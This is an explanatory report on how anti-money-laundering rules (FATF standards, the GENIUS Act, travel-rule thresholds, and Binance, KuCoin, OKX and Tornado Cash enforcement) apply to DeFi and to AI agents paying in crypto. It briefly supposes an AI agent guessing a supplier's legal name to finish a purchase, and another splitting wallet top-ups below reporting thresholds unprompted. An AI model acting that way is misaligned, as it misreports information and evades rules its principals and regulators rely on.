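Decentralised finance (DeFi) is where regulators have thought hardest about services with no obvious firm in the middle. A decentralised exchange, for example, is a set of blockchain programs that hold pools of coins and swap one kind for another at a price set by a formula. Users normally keep their own keys. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (July 2026) puts the assets deposited in DeFi programs at about $86.6 billion in May 2026, up roughly 85% in three years. This is still a small part of the crypto market.

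FATF never treats the program itself as a VASP, but a person with "control or sufficient influence" over the service is a VASP if they provide or actively facilitate financial services. Control means being able to make key decisions, such as changing or stopping the program, spending its funds, deciding who may use it or choosing the people who run it. FATF also considers whether someone draws a significant economic benefit from the service, but it does not count the ordinary gains of token holders who have no influence over the service.

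Some signs of control are visible in the blockchain record or the program's code:

- a power to upgrade, pause or shut down the program, especially one that the holder has not disclosed
- a power to set fees, risk limits or other terms without anyone else's agreement
- a power to choose or override the price data on which the program relies
- fees and profits that flow to particular addresses
- votes concentrated in few hands, including through delegation or low turnout.

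Others require evidence from outside the blockchain:

- holding the keys or signing powers needed to carry out decisions
- running the website or app through which people reach the service
- a company or foundation that employs the main developers, manages the treasury or pays suppliers
- setting the development plan or managing servers on which the service depends
- control over the official branding and announcements.

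FATF does not give these signs fixed weights. Someone who posts the project's announcements may have no say in anything else, while a person with an undisclosed power to withdraw users' money clearly has control. In one fraud that FATF describes, the people behind the SafeMoon token told investors they had locked away the coins supporting its market, but they had kept the ability to withdraw them and made more than $7 million.

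The voting test helps when a holder spreads 60% of a DAO's tokens over six addresses. Supervisors should look for wallets that behave as if one person runs them, and add their votes together. They should also check what the votes can do, because a majority of tokens gives little control if a small group can veto the result or change the program without a vote.

FATF sorts DeFi services into three categories:

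- *Centralised.* Identifiable people have control or sufficient influence. FATF wants countries to license or register them, whatever the service calls itself.
- *Centralised, with controllers who are hard to identify.* Somebody is in charge, perhaps behind a set of anonymous addresses. The duties still apply in law, but a supervisor may have nobody on whom to impose them.
- *Truly decentralised.* Nobody has control or sufficient influence, so the standards do not apply.

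To find out who controls a service in the middle category, supervisors should trace transactions, watch who votes and who signs, and ask exchanges, police and foreign authorities for help. If they have tried every reasonable means and still can't find the controllers, they may treat the service much like a truly decentralised one. They then act through the regulated firms connected to it. For example, an exchange may have to identify the users behind money that arrives from the service, and a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze coins held there.

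This is a practical answer, but it rewards concealment, because a controller who hides successfully avoids paying for a licence and a compliance department. FATF tries to limit this advantage by telling supervisors to keep looking for controllers, particularly where the risks are high.

The test also gives developers a reason to leave out a safety feature if they want to be sure of staying outside the rules. A power to pause a program lets its developers stop a theft in progress, but FATF says that a disclosed emergency power "may or may not" indicate control. FATF suggests that countries publish good practice for emergency controls, which would help if it made clear which powers developers can keep without becoming VASPs.

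### Why regulating the website may miss AI agents

Websites and apps are the most promising place to apply DeFi rules, because most people need one to use the underlying programs. The operator of a website is also easier to find than the controller of a program. According to FATF, a Japanese government working group suggested in December 2025 that businesses providing these websites and apps to residents may need to carry out customer due diligence. France's financial regulators have explored building checks into the programs, for example by requiring users to prove, without revealing their names, that they have passed an identity check.

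An AI agent needs a website much less than a person does. It can read a program's published instructions and send a signed transaction directly to the blockchain, as ordinary trading software already does. Rules for interfaces would therefore cover a person swapping coins by hand but could miss an agent that holds its own keys and makes the same swap. The French approach would cover both, because the program would reject any address without the required proof. However, it would work only for programs whose developers adopted it, and an agent could use other programs.

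### How many countries apply the rules

Few countries have put FATF's approach to DeFi into practice. In its 2026 survey, FATF received answers from 142 jurisdictions:

| Step taken on DeFi | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Say their risk-mitigation measures apply to DeFi services | 44 |
| Have assessed the risks | 26 |
| Require a licence or registration | 4 |
| Have actually licensed or registered a service | 2 |
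| Report having taken enforcement action | 1 |

The figure of 44 jurisdictions is the least informative, because a general crypto law can "apply" to DeFi without anyone using it that way. Some 132 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that qualified as a VASP. At most ten had identified one, so most of the 44 have rules but no known service to apply them to.

Some of these countries may have nothing to find. FATF estimates that North America and Europe account for about 60% of DeFi activity, and that 12 programs hold over 60% of the deposits. A small country with few crypto users could reasonably spend its supervisors' time elsewhere. But FATF also reports that authorities lack technical expertise and struggle to work out who controls a service with no legal form, or which country is responsible for it. These problems would exist in a large market too.

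Bermuda has licensed a DeFi exchange, DerivaDex, for a trial limited to 1,000 active users. The company does not hold its clients' funds, but it has hired another firm to verify their identity documents, match their faces and monitor their activity. So a service can have its customers checked without holding their money. But DerivaDex applied for its licence, and the authorities know how it is governed, so it is a poor guide to services whose controllers want to stay hidden.

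### An analogy with the four cases

FATF has not applied its three DeFi categories to AI agents, and applying them here is only an analogy. The control test identifies who is responsible for providing a financial service to others. An AI agent that buys shoes or data is a customer, so its principal does not become a VASP by controlling it. But the categories are still useful for agents because they separate whether anyone is in charge from whether an authority can find that person, two questions that are easy to confuse.

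The card agent and the custodial agent resemble centralised services with identifiable controllers. The self-keyed agent resembles services whose controllers exist but are hard to identify, and the ownerless agent resembles truly decentralised services.

Several of FATF's indicators also work well for self-keyed agents. An investigator could ask who can change the agent's instructions, replace its model or switch it off. They could also check the blockchain for who first funded its wallet and where any surplus goes. Ling and colleagues used this kind of evidence to group x402 wallets by operator. Grouping shows that one person probably runs many wallets, but identifying that person requires a record from outside the blockchain, such as a server bill or an exchange account.

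Due diligence rules often don't cover the companies most likely to have a record of who runs an AI agent. A hosting company knows who pays for the server, and a model developer may know who pays for access to the model. Supplying these services does not by itself make either company a virtual asset service provider (VASP), so neither has to verify the customer's name or report a suspicious payment. Police can still ask for any records the companies keep. An operator who runs a downloadable model on their own computer may not appear in either company's records.

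For an ownerless agent, the analogy leads to FATF's fallback of working through the regulated firms that deal with it. An exchange could refuse its coins, for example. The hosting company could do more by shutting down the server, but anti-money-laundering rules do not require it to. If the agent offered financial services to others, FATF could also treat whoever launched it as a VASP, because a VASP's duties begin at launch. The 2021 guidance makes this point most strongly for people who keep some control or profit, and is less clear about how long the duties last for someone who has given up both.

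The incentive to give up emergency powers also applies to AI agents, where it is more troubling. If the ability to switch an agent off became the main evidence of responsibility for what it does, a principal who feared liability would have a reason to give up that ability. A rule for AI agents could avoid this by holding whoever decided to deploy an agent responsible for it, whether or not they can still stop it.

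### American rules for stablecoin issuers

Almost every x402 payment uses a stablecoin, and large stablecoins have issuers that regulators can find. The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires approved issuers of payment stablecoins to follow the Bank Secrecy Act as financial institutions. Until the new framework takes effect, American issuers have only the duties of money transmitters.

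Regulators proposed two sets of rules to carry out this part of the Act. A FinCEN proposal covers issuers' anti-money-laundering programs, record-keeping and reporting. The joint proposal published in the Federal Register in June 2026 covers customer identification, including how far an issuer must look beyond the people who deal with it directly.

The joint proposal divides stablecoin activity into two markets. In the primary market, the issuer deals directly with someone, for example by selling or redeeming coins. In the secondary market, other people transfer coins among themselves, and the issuer is involved only through the smart contract that records the transfer. The identification duty applies only to the primary market, so it does not cover an AI agent's x402 payments.

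The agencies base this partly on the Act's wording, which requires issuers to identify their "account holders". They also point out that other financial institutions have to identify people they have a formal relationship with, and that a smart contract does not collect the information needed to verify anyone. They fear that a duty to identify everyone who transfers a coin could "cripple the industry".

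The practical objection to covering only direct customers is that issuers have few of them. According to the Federal Register, many issuers deal mainly with a small number of large companies, such as exchanges, which distribute the coins to everyone else. The proposal also excludes banks and other federally regulated financial institutions from its definition of a customer. An issuer could therefore comply fully while identifying only a few dozen trading firms, even if millions of people and programs used its coins.

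Exchanges check their own customers, but not whoever later receives the coins in an unhosted wallet. FATF identifies a "structural gap" here, and the American proposal leaves it open by design.

As a middle course, an issuer could write its smart contract to accept transfers only between addresses whose owners had proved to a trusted firm that they had passed an identity check. The issuer would then not have to collect identity documents from millions of users. But stablecoins would become less like cash and more like bank deposits, which would give people who wanted something like cash a reason to move to another coin. The agencies' argument against making issuers identify every user themselves is convincing, but it is less convincing against a system that relies on other firms' checks.

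The proposal is more flexible about how an issuer identifies the customers it does have. A state-issued mobile driving licence could count as an identity document. An issuer could also use a private digital credential that confirms who someone is without disclosing anything else, if that was appropriate for the risk. A principal redeeming coins could therefore use the kind of bank-backed credential envisaged in AP2.

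The GENIUS Act also suggests that Congress wants to keep some software businesses out of financial regulation. Its definition of a digital asset service provider, which the joint proposal adopts with small changes, covers businesses that exchange, transfer or hold digital assets for others. It excludes people who develop or operate "self-custodial software interfaces", meaning programs through which users control their own coins, but FATF treats running such an interface as a possible sign of control. The American definition does not decide who is a money transmitter, so it gives wallet developers no general immunity. It is still more encouraging than FATF's report for companies building wallet software for self-keyed agents.

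The agencies accepted comments on the joint proposal until 21 August 2026. They asked, among other things, whether "formal relationship" is clear enough and how to treat a stranger who asks to redeem coins. The proposal binds nobody until the agencies adopt a final rule, and they could change the treatment of secondary-market transfers before then. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

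## Passing on the names of payer and payee

A firm that has identified its own customer may still know nothing about the person at the other end of a payment. The travel rule therefore requires the payer's firm to send both parties' details to the payee's firm. US regulators adopted such a rule for ordinary money in the 1990s, and FATF extended its own version, Recommendation 16, to crypto in 2019. The rule works best when a regulated firm handles each end of the payment, and it doesn't apply when neither end has one.

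### A transfer between two exchanges

Suppose a company's custodial agent buys $2,000 of market research from a supplier with an account at a different exchange. Under FATF's standard, the transfer should go like this:

1. The AI agent orders the transfer and gives the supplier's name and receiving address. The company's exchange verified the company's identity when it opened the account. It needs the supplier's name too, but doesn't have to verify it.
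2. The exchange works out which firm controls the receiving address. Nothing in an address shows this, so the exchange asks its customer or consults a blockchain-tracing firm. It should also check that the other firm is a legitimate business that can keep personal data safe.
3. The exchange screens the supplier's name against sanctions lists.
4. It sends the supplier's exchange a message with the names and wallet addresses of both parties, plus a further detail about the company, such as its physical address. The message goes through a private channel, because anyone can read the blockchain. It has to arrive before the coins or at the same time.
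5. The company's exchange submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The supplier's exchange compares the payee's name with its own verified customer, screens the company's name and looks for missing details. It can't stop the coins from arriving, so if something is wrong it has to hold them or send them back.

Both exchanges keep the information in case investigators ask for it. They don't report the transfer to the government unless they find it suspicious or another rule requires a report.

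An AI agent may fail at the first step because the x402 protocol requires a seller to quote a price and a payment address, but not to give a legal name. An agent that had to supply the name would need to find it elsewhere, and might guess if it had been instructed to complete the purchase. The supplier's exchange would catch a wrong name at the last step, after the coins had moved.

### When one end is an unhosted wallet

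If the supplier uses an unhosted wallet, the company's exchange has nobody to send the message to. FATF still expects the exchange to get the supplier's name from the company and keep it. The exchange usually has no way to check the name, since it has no relationship with the supplier.

The same problem arises in reverse when a self-keyed agent pays a seller whose account is at an exchange. The seller's exchange is supposed to find out who paid. It can only ask the seller, but an x402 seller never learned the buyer's name. The exchange must then decide whether to credit money from an unknown payer. FATF recommends enhanced checks on unhosted wallets that seem riskier.

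The European Union's Transfer of Funds Regulation, which has covered crypto since 30 December 2024, also requires a check on who owns the wallet. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to an unhosted wallet, or receives more than that from one, the firm must assess whether the wallet belongs to that customer. The customer can prove this by signing a message with the wallet's private key or by sending a tiny sum from it.

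An AI agent that holds the key could pass either test in a second. Passing would show that the customer, or software cooperating with the customer, controls the wallet at the time of the test, but not who can use the key later. If the wallet belongs to somebody else, such as a supplier, the payment isn't automatically forbidden, but the firm has to take precautions that match the risk, which can include identifying the owner.

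Most x402 payments by agents that hold their own keys probably go between two unhosted wallets, so the travel rule doesn't apply to them unless regulators treat the facilitator as a virtual asset service provider.

### Three sets of thresholds

FATF lets countries reduce the requirements for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. In the United States the requirements apply from $3,000, and the EU has no minimum for crypto.

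| | FATF standard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details required | From 1,000 dollars or euros, or lower if a country chooses | From $3,000 | For any amount |
| Smaller transfers | Both names, with wallet addresses or a reference number; no verification unless suspicious | No travel-rule duty | Same as larger transfers |
| Payer's details | Name, wallet or account, and one of: address, identity number, customer number, date and place of birth | Name, address and any account number | Name, wallet and account, plus either address with document and customer numbers, or date and place of birth |
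| Payee's details | Name and wallet or account | Whatever the payer's firm received | Name, wallet and account |
| Unhosted wallet at the other end | Get the details from the customer | Keep a record of the customer's order; no separate duty to identify the wallet's owner | Get the details from the customer; above €1,000, check whether the customer owns the wallet |

The American rule is the loosest about payees. A firm must pass on the payee's name, account number and "any other specific identifier" only if the customer supplied them, so an exchange that received only a wallet address may have nothing else to pass on.

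All three regimes exclude most card purchases. FATF and the EU exempt a card payment for goods or services if the card number accompanies it through the payment chain, since investigators can use the number to find the cardholder. The same reasoning applies to a card agent's token. The consumer's purchase of $115 running shoes therefore needs no travel-rule message, although the shoes cost far more than the typical x402 purchase.

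### Two hundred thousand payments of two cents

Thresholds were designed for people who make a few sizeable payments. Suppose a company's AI agent buys web data for two cents a request and makes 200,000 payments to 3,000 sellers in a 30-day month. It averages nearly five payments a minute but spends only $4,000, or about $1.33 per seller.

The duties depend on where the agent keeps its money. The table assumes that the country applying FATF's standard has adopted the 1,000 threshold and that nothing looks suspicious.

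| How the money moves | FATF standard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 payments from an exchange account to sellers' accounts at other firms | Send both names each time | Nothing | Send full details each time |
| 200,000 payments from an exchange account to sellers' unhosted wallets | Collect both names each time | Nothing | Collect full details each time |
| 200,000 payments from the agent's unhosted wallet to sellers' accounts | Sellers' firms collect both names each time | Nothing | Sellers' firms collect full details each time |
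| 200,000 payments between unhosted wallets | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| One $4,000 top-up from an exchange to the agent's unhosted wallet | Collect full details | Keep a record of the order | Collect full details and check who owns the wallet |

European law is hard to reconcile with payments this small. If each message cost a firm one cent to prepare, send and check, the month's messages would cost $2,000, half the price of the data. If the principal were an individual, the exchange would also send that person's home address or birth date 200,000 times, each time to a firm whose customer had sold two cents' worth of data.

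An exchange could cut the number of transfers from 200,000 to 3,000 by letting the agent run up a bill with each seller and settling once a month. But sellers would then have to trust the agent to pay, and one of the main attractions of x402 is that they don't have to.

The EU still has a good reason to set no minimum. Software can split a large crypto transfer into thousands of small ones at almost no cost, so any threshold would let criminals easily avoid the rule. Legislators considering an exemption for AI agents' payments would have to accept that launderers could use it too.

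### Do linked payments count together?

A rule that added the agent's payments together could change the result, depending on which payments it counted. Counting all payments from one payer to one payee would change little here, because the average seller gets only $1.33. Counting all of the payer's payments, whoever received them, would bring the total to $1,000 at the 50,000th payment, on the eighth day, and to $3,000 at the 150,000th, on the 23rd.

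Existing law adds payments together only in some settings. Under FATF's Recommendation 10, firms count one-off transactions together if they appear linked to decide whether they must identify a customer. Recommendation 16 has been less explicit about linked transfers. EU law counts linked transfers towards a €1,000 threshold for transfers of ordinary money out of the Union, and European supervisors' guidelines have treated payments from the same payer to the same payee within a short period as linked. For crypto, EU law requires the payer's and payee's details to accompany every transfer, so transfers don't need to be added up for that purpose. The wallet-ownership check applies to a single transfer of more than €1,000.

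The US travel rule applies to each order separately. US firms add up a customer's transactions over a day for a different report, but only those in banknotes and coins. An exchange must also consider patterns when it looks for suspicious activity. US money transmitters must report suspicious transactions that involve or add up to at least $2,000, so the exchange would have to report the agent's $4,000 if it had grounds for suspicion.

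Adding up the payments also requires someone to see them all. If an operator split the agent's spending across accounts at ten exchanges, each exchange would handle $400 and none would notice the total. Anyone can add up the payments from one unhosted wallet address, but nobody has a duty to do so.

### How this differs from structuring

Structuring means splitting a transaction into smaller ones to evade a reporting or record-keeping rule. It is a crime in the United States, even if the money comes from a legal source. The prosecutor has to prove that purpose, and small payments alone don't prove it. The agent pays two cents because that is the price of a request, and it would pay the same if no threshold existed.

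Structuring is harder to identify in the agent's funding. The principal could send the agent $4,000 once a month or $133 a day. The daily payments would stay below the American threshold for keeping a record and the European threshold for checking the wallet. But they are also safer, because a thief who hijacked the wallet would get at most a day's money. They would be structuring only if the principal chose them to avoid the record, and the transfers would look the same either way.

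An AI agent might start making the smaller payments without being told to. If its principal told it to keep the wallet funded with as little delay as possible, it could learn that transfers of $2,900 arrive sooner than transfers of $3,100. The principal may know nothing about thresholds. It is unclear how a court would treat this, since the American offence depends on a person's purpose. A principal who discovered the pattern and let it continue would have a much weaker defence. The simplest protection is for the principal to fix the size and timing of top-ups and record the reasons.

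Criminals use very small transfers. FATF reports that ISIL and Al-Qaeda increasingly prefer stablecoins to bitcoin, and that they change wallet addresses, split funds into tiny amounts and pass them through several firms with minimal checks. A launderer with 3,000 addresses could copy the data-buying agent's payments exactly by sending $1.33 to each address, then have every address forward the money to the same place. No individual travel-rule message would look suspicious. To detect the scheme, an investigator would have to check whether the sellers are independent of one another and of the payer, as researchers did when they traced x402 payments on Base.

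### Whose name goes in the payer field?

FATF and the EU define the payer as the account holder who allows the transfer or, if there is no account, the person who orders it. When a custodial agent trades from its company's account, the payer is the company, so the AI agent's name doesn't belong in the payer field. Screening that name against a sanctions list would not identify who benefits from the payment.

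Some platforms that run agents for many customers keep all the customers' money in one exchange account and make every payment from it. The exchange knows the platform as its customer, so it may put the platform's name in the message. The supplier's exchange would then see one company making an enormous number of payments for no obvious reason, and would not learn who the real principals are.

The right name depends on what the platform does. If it holds coins for its customers and pays on their instructions, it is probably a virtual asset service provider itself. It should then put the principal's name in the message, and the exchange should pass the name on. If the platform instead buys data with its own money and resells it to its users at a markup, it is the payer, just as a supermarket is the payer when it buys milk.

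A platform could describe itself as a reseller to avoid collecting names. Supervisors could test that description by asking who bears the loss if the data is useless, and whether customers can withdraw their unspent balances. A customer who can withdraw the money still has a claim to it, which suggests that the platform is holding money for others.

The legal payer for a self-keyed agent is the person who holds the wallet and allows the payment. This definition is correct, but it doesn't help a seller's exchange that has only a wallet address learn that person's name. If the agent has no owner, there may be no truthful name to enter for the payer.

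### An extra field for the AI agent

None of the three regimes requires a payment message to identify the software that started the payment. IVMS 101, a widely used format for travel-rule messages, has fields for human beings and legal persons but none designed for an AI agent. Regulators or industry groups could add a field for the agent next to the principal's name.

An agent identifier would let the payee's firm recognise payments from the same agent, judge their speed against that agent's past behaviour, and avoid mistaking them for signs that a person's account had been hijacked. If a company ran 40 agents and one malfunctioned, the firm could hold that agent's payments and let the rest through. The identifier could also point to the principal's signed mandate.

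The field would need rules about who issues the agent's identifier. If owners could make up identifiers for their agents, a launderer could use a new one for each payment. An ERC-8004 number lasts longer but isn't tied to a verified person. A number issued by the firm that checked the principal would be more useful, because an investigator could trace it to that firm. The firm would also have to decide whether two copies of an agent share a number. For spending limits, one number per mandate seems best, since the copies share the principal's permission.

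A permanent identifier would raise the same privacy problem as signed browsing requests. The payee's firm could instead receive a number that changes every month, while the issuer keeps a record of which numbers belong to the same agent. Changing the number would make it harder to spot an agent that spreads its payments over a long period.

An agent field wouldn't help with payments between unhosted wallets, where no firm sends a message. It also wouldn't expose a dishonest principal who left it blank and presented the payments as their own. It would be useful for honest custodial agents, provided no firm accepted it in place of the principal's name.

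### The 2025 revision of Recommendation 16

FATF revised Recommendation 16 in June 2025 to reflect new payment products, companies and message formats. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains that the revision clarifies the duties of each firm in a payment chain, strengthens the information requirements and sets rules for cross-border cash withdrawals. FATF expects every country to be ready by the end of 2030.

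For payments above 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals in different countries, the standard information will be the payer's name, address and date of birth. FATF kept the exemption for card purchases of goods and services, so the card agent's ordinary shopping remains exempt.

The revision also introduces alignment checks, in which a firm compares the payee details in a payment with the account that will receive the money. These could protect AI agents from a common fraud. Suppose a criminal sends a company's purchasing agent an invoice in a real supplier's name but with the criminal's account number. An alignment check could show that the name and account don't match before the company loses its money. A hijacked agent might ignore the warning, so the company should have ordinary code block the payment or send it to a human.

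Alignment checks work because the payee's bank knows its customer's name. An unhosted wallet has no such record, so an agent that pays invoices in stablecoins to such a wallet gets no comparable protection.

On 24 June 2026, FATF published draft guidance with practical examples and took comments until 21 August. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the guidance isn't meant to change the obligations. It could still matter a good deal for agent platforms, because its explanations of who does what in a payment chain will influence how national supervisors treat a company between the customer and the bank.

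### Laws that few supervisors enforce

In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed travel-rule legislation. Another 11 were working on it, and seven had done neither. But 55 of the 91 (60%) had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on compliance, such as issuing findings or directives.

FATF suggests that many of these laws are recent and that supervisors are still setting up their systems. Some supervisors may also be working with firms to fix problems, or have cases in progress. These explanations are plausible, but they don't help an exchange that must rely on a foreign firm's messages today.

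The figures are also self-reported, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network didn't answer the survey. Outside assessors have been more critical. By April 2026 they had judged 149 jurisdictions against FATF's requirement for preventive measures at crypto firms, which includes the travel rule, and found that 43 met or mostly met it and 45 didn't meet it at all. The two sets of figures may both be accurate, because the requirement covers more than the travel rule and some of the assessments are older than the survey.

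Gaps in one country weaken the rule in others. An exchange in a country with the rule may need to send the required information to an exchange that has no system for receiving it. The sender can refuse the transfer and lose the business, or make the transfer without passing on the information. A custodial agent that chooses its own suppliers would run into this problem often, because it might deal with sellers in dozens of countries in one afternoon.

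### What FinCEN withdrew in autumn 2026

On 5 October, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals for much stricter US rules. One covered unhosted wallets and the other covered mixers, which are services that pool many users' coins so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals.

According to CryptoSlate, the December 2020 wallet proposal would have required banks and money services businesses to report certain crypto transactions over $10,000 that involved unhosted wallets or certain foreign ones. Above $3,000, they would have had to keep records and verify their customers. CryptoSlate says the Treasury listed the proposal as withdrawn in April 2024, while Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* dates the official withdrawal to August of that year. The October 2026 notice removed any remaining doubt that the proposal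 had been withdrawn.

The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade association, had objected that the reporting requirements were "technically impossible in most cases", because a wallet address doesn't reveal its owner's identity. That is a serious problem for a firm trying to verify a stranger. But the association also described the proposal as requiring wallet users to collect and report information, when the duties would have fallen on banks and money services businesses, which could at least have asked their own customers whom they were paying, as European firms now have to.

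The mixer rule, which FinCEN proposed in 2023, would have required financial institutions to record and report transactions they suspected of involving foreign mixing. The headline of Pape (2026), *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, points to its original purpose. Ransomware gangs demand payment in crypto and use mixers to make the payments hard to trace. Mixers also have lawful users who don't want every shop they pay to see their balance. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Kills Proposed Crypto Rules After Commenters Warn of Chilling Effect* (2026) reflects concern that the proposals would discourage legitimate activity.

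FinCEN said it had considered the comments and was withdrawing both proposals as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and to keep digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose".

A third withdrawal followed on 6 November. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had jointly proposed a threshold of $250 instead of $3,000 for keeping records of transfers into or out of the United States, and FinCEN had separately proposed the same reduction for the travel rule. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that both thresholds will stay at $3,000. The agencies also dropped wording that would have said explicitly that the rules cover crypto. The travel rule still applies to crypto under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, but guidance is easier to change than a regulation.

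*FinCEN and Fed drop $250 crypto Travel Rule proposal* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that FinCEN originally justified the proposal by arguing that criminals had moved to smaller transfers, partly to stay below the existing threshold. By 2026, FinCEN and the Fed's main reason for dropping it was that it was out of date. Crypto markets and the law had changed during the more than five years it sat idle, so the agencies argued that any new version should start with fresh public comments.

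The agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters said the lower threshold would burden small institutions and make it harder for people to send money to their families, and that these senders might turn to less supervised services. Halvorsen reports that Coin Center, a crypto policy group, called it warrantless financial surveillance. Others wanted a higher threshold, because the $3,000 figure dates from 1995 and inflation has roughly halved its value.

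*FinCEN Hands Crypto A Free Pass to Loot, Steal, and Plunder*, a blog post from Anti-money Laundering - WTF?, criticizes the withdrawal and accuses the agencies of abandoning their "statutory and moral responsibilities" to protect the financial system. That goes too far, since firms must still keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and report suspicious transfers well below that amount. But the agencies offered no replacement, and FinCEN's 2020 concern about smaller transfers has become more pressing now that software can split a payment at almost no cost.

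The $250 threshold would not have applied to the data-buying agent's two-cent payments or its daily top-ups of $133, but it would have applied to weekly top-ups of about $933 if they crossed the border. The wallet proposal would probably have mattered more for self-keyed agents, because it covered coins leaving a firm that knows its customer. When an American exchange sends $4,000 to an agent's unhosted wallet, it must keep a record of its own customer's order, but the travel rule doesn't require it to find out who controls the wallet.

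## What crypto enforcement shows about who is held responsible

US authorities have punished crypto exchanges that held customers' coins without checking who the customers were, and have also convicted people who built and ran software that never held customers' coins. The law on exchanges is fairly settled, but courts, prosecutors and FinCEN have given different answers about whether people who can't control money can be responsible for moving it. As of early December 2026, no due diligence case appears to have involved an AI agent, so these are the nearest precedents.

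### Binance's unchecked accounts

In November 2023, Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty to anti-money-laundering, licensing and sanctions offences. The Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* puts the forfeiture at $2.5 billion and the criminal fine at $1.8 billion. FinCEN imposed a $3.4 billion penalty and a five-year monitor. These sums overlap because the agencies credited some payments toward each other's penalties.

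For four years, anyone could open a Binance account with only an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) found that Binance did no due diligence on these accounts. Binance couldn't screen the holders against sanctions lists because it didn't have their names. In August 2018, an outside contractor warned Binance's compliance chief that hackers who had stolen more than $130 million seemed to be keeping their withdrawals just under the two-bitcoin limit.

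The closest parallel to an AI agent platform in the case involves firms that Binance called exchange brokers. Each could open an unlimited number of sub-accounts for its own clients, who traded on Binance but registered only with the broker. Binance didn't start evaluating the brokers' identity checks until 2022, and it still had about 100 brokers that November. When FinCEN reviewed roughly half of them, 22 appeared to place no restrictions on American users, and one Russian broker offered accounts to anyone with an email address.

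Customers Binance already knew used brokers to get around its checks. One trading firm with American ties had already changed its registration three times when a broker offered it a sub-account. The broker said it could do the identity checks itself and the firm could "connect via API" (an application programming interface, which lets software send orders). The broker may therefore have known who the client was, but Binance had little reason to rely on that because it wasn't examining brokers' checks.

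A platform that gave each customer's AI agent a sub-account under one exchange account would create the same problem. The settlement doesn't rule out sub-accounts, but Binance agreed to stop opening anonymous ones. An exchange would be unwise to accept a platform's untested assurance that it knows its users.

Software already did much of the trading on Binance, which advertised that its programming interface could process 200,000 orders in 24 hours. FinCEN treated the trading firms as the customers. Americans had developed and tested one firm's trading algorithms, and FinCEN counted this as evidence that the firm depended on the United States. The same kind of evidence could help locate the company behind a custodial agent.

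Binance also admitted knowing that its matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, would inevitably pair Americans with users in Iran. Between January 2018 and May 2022 it did so in trades worth more than $898 million. No employee had to choose those trades, but Binance was responsible because it knew the program would make them and left out a control that would have prevented them. An AI agent's principal could make the same mistake, although it is harder to prove that somebody foresaw an agent's actions than a matching engine's.

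### KuCoin and OKX

In early 2025, two more exchanges pleaded guilty to operating unlicensed money transmitting businesses. KuCoin's operator agreed in January to pay nearly $300 million and leave the US market for at least two years. KuCoin had about 1.5 million registered US users and didn't require identification until July 2023, after it learned of the criminal investigation, and then only from new customers. Earlier, it had told a user who said they were American that identity checks weren't mandatory.

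OKX's operator agreed in February to pay more than $504 million. The exchange officially barred Americans, but prosecutors quoted an employee telling an American that "you could just put a random country and it should go through". As at Binance, customers could also trade through an intermediary without the exchange learning their names, in this case through outside services called "non-disclosure brokers".

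All three exchanges held customers' coins and could have refused to open accounts. Their cases depended on custody and on how much the companies knew, and none could seriously argue that someone else should have made the checks. Profit mainly affected the size of the penalty. KuCoin forfeited $184.5 million, about what it had earned in fees from American users.

A separate settlement held Binance's business partner Paxos responsible. Paxos had issued a dollar stablecoin under Binance's brand. American Banker's *Paxos fined $48.5M over AML and Binance oversight failures* reports that the company agreed to pay New York a $26.5 million penalty and spend another $22 million on compliance, partly because of weak due diligence on Binance. Paxos said the problems had been identified more than two and a half years earlier and it had since fixed them. A stablecoin issuer that partnered with an AI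 agent platform could face similar questions about the platform, even without a duty to identify everyone who used the coins.

### What happened to the people in charge

Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program, resigned as chief executive and paid a $50 million fine. In April 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison, though prosecutors had asked for three years. Binance's former compliance chief, Samuel Lim, agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty. KuCoin's two founders each forfeited about $2.7 million and gave up their roles under deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors announced no charges against OKX's executives.

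President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026) counts 87 people and one corporation pardoned in the first year of Trump's second term, more than half of them for white-collar offences. The corporation ran BitMEX, another exchange convicted of anti-money-laundering failures, and Trump also pardoned BitMEX's founders. The White House said it was interested in people whom the previous administration had "overprosecuted".

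The pardon probably weakened the warning to executives. A manager weighing the cost of identity checks can now see that the most prominent person convicted for omitting them served four months and was later pardoned. The pardon didn't change Binance's duties as a company or refund its penalties.

### Sanctions on a program nobody could own

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as ten ether, and keeps a secret code. To withdraw the same amount to a new address, the user proves mathematically that they know one of the codes, without revealing which one. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so the amounts can't link a withdrawal to a deposit. In May 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the main pools, and nobody has been able to alter or stop those pools since.

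In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, a crypto mixer. OFAC said North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Six users sued with Coinbase's backing, arguing that the law did not let OFAC sanction the mixer's programs.

The sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that the statute didn't cover Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools. OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

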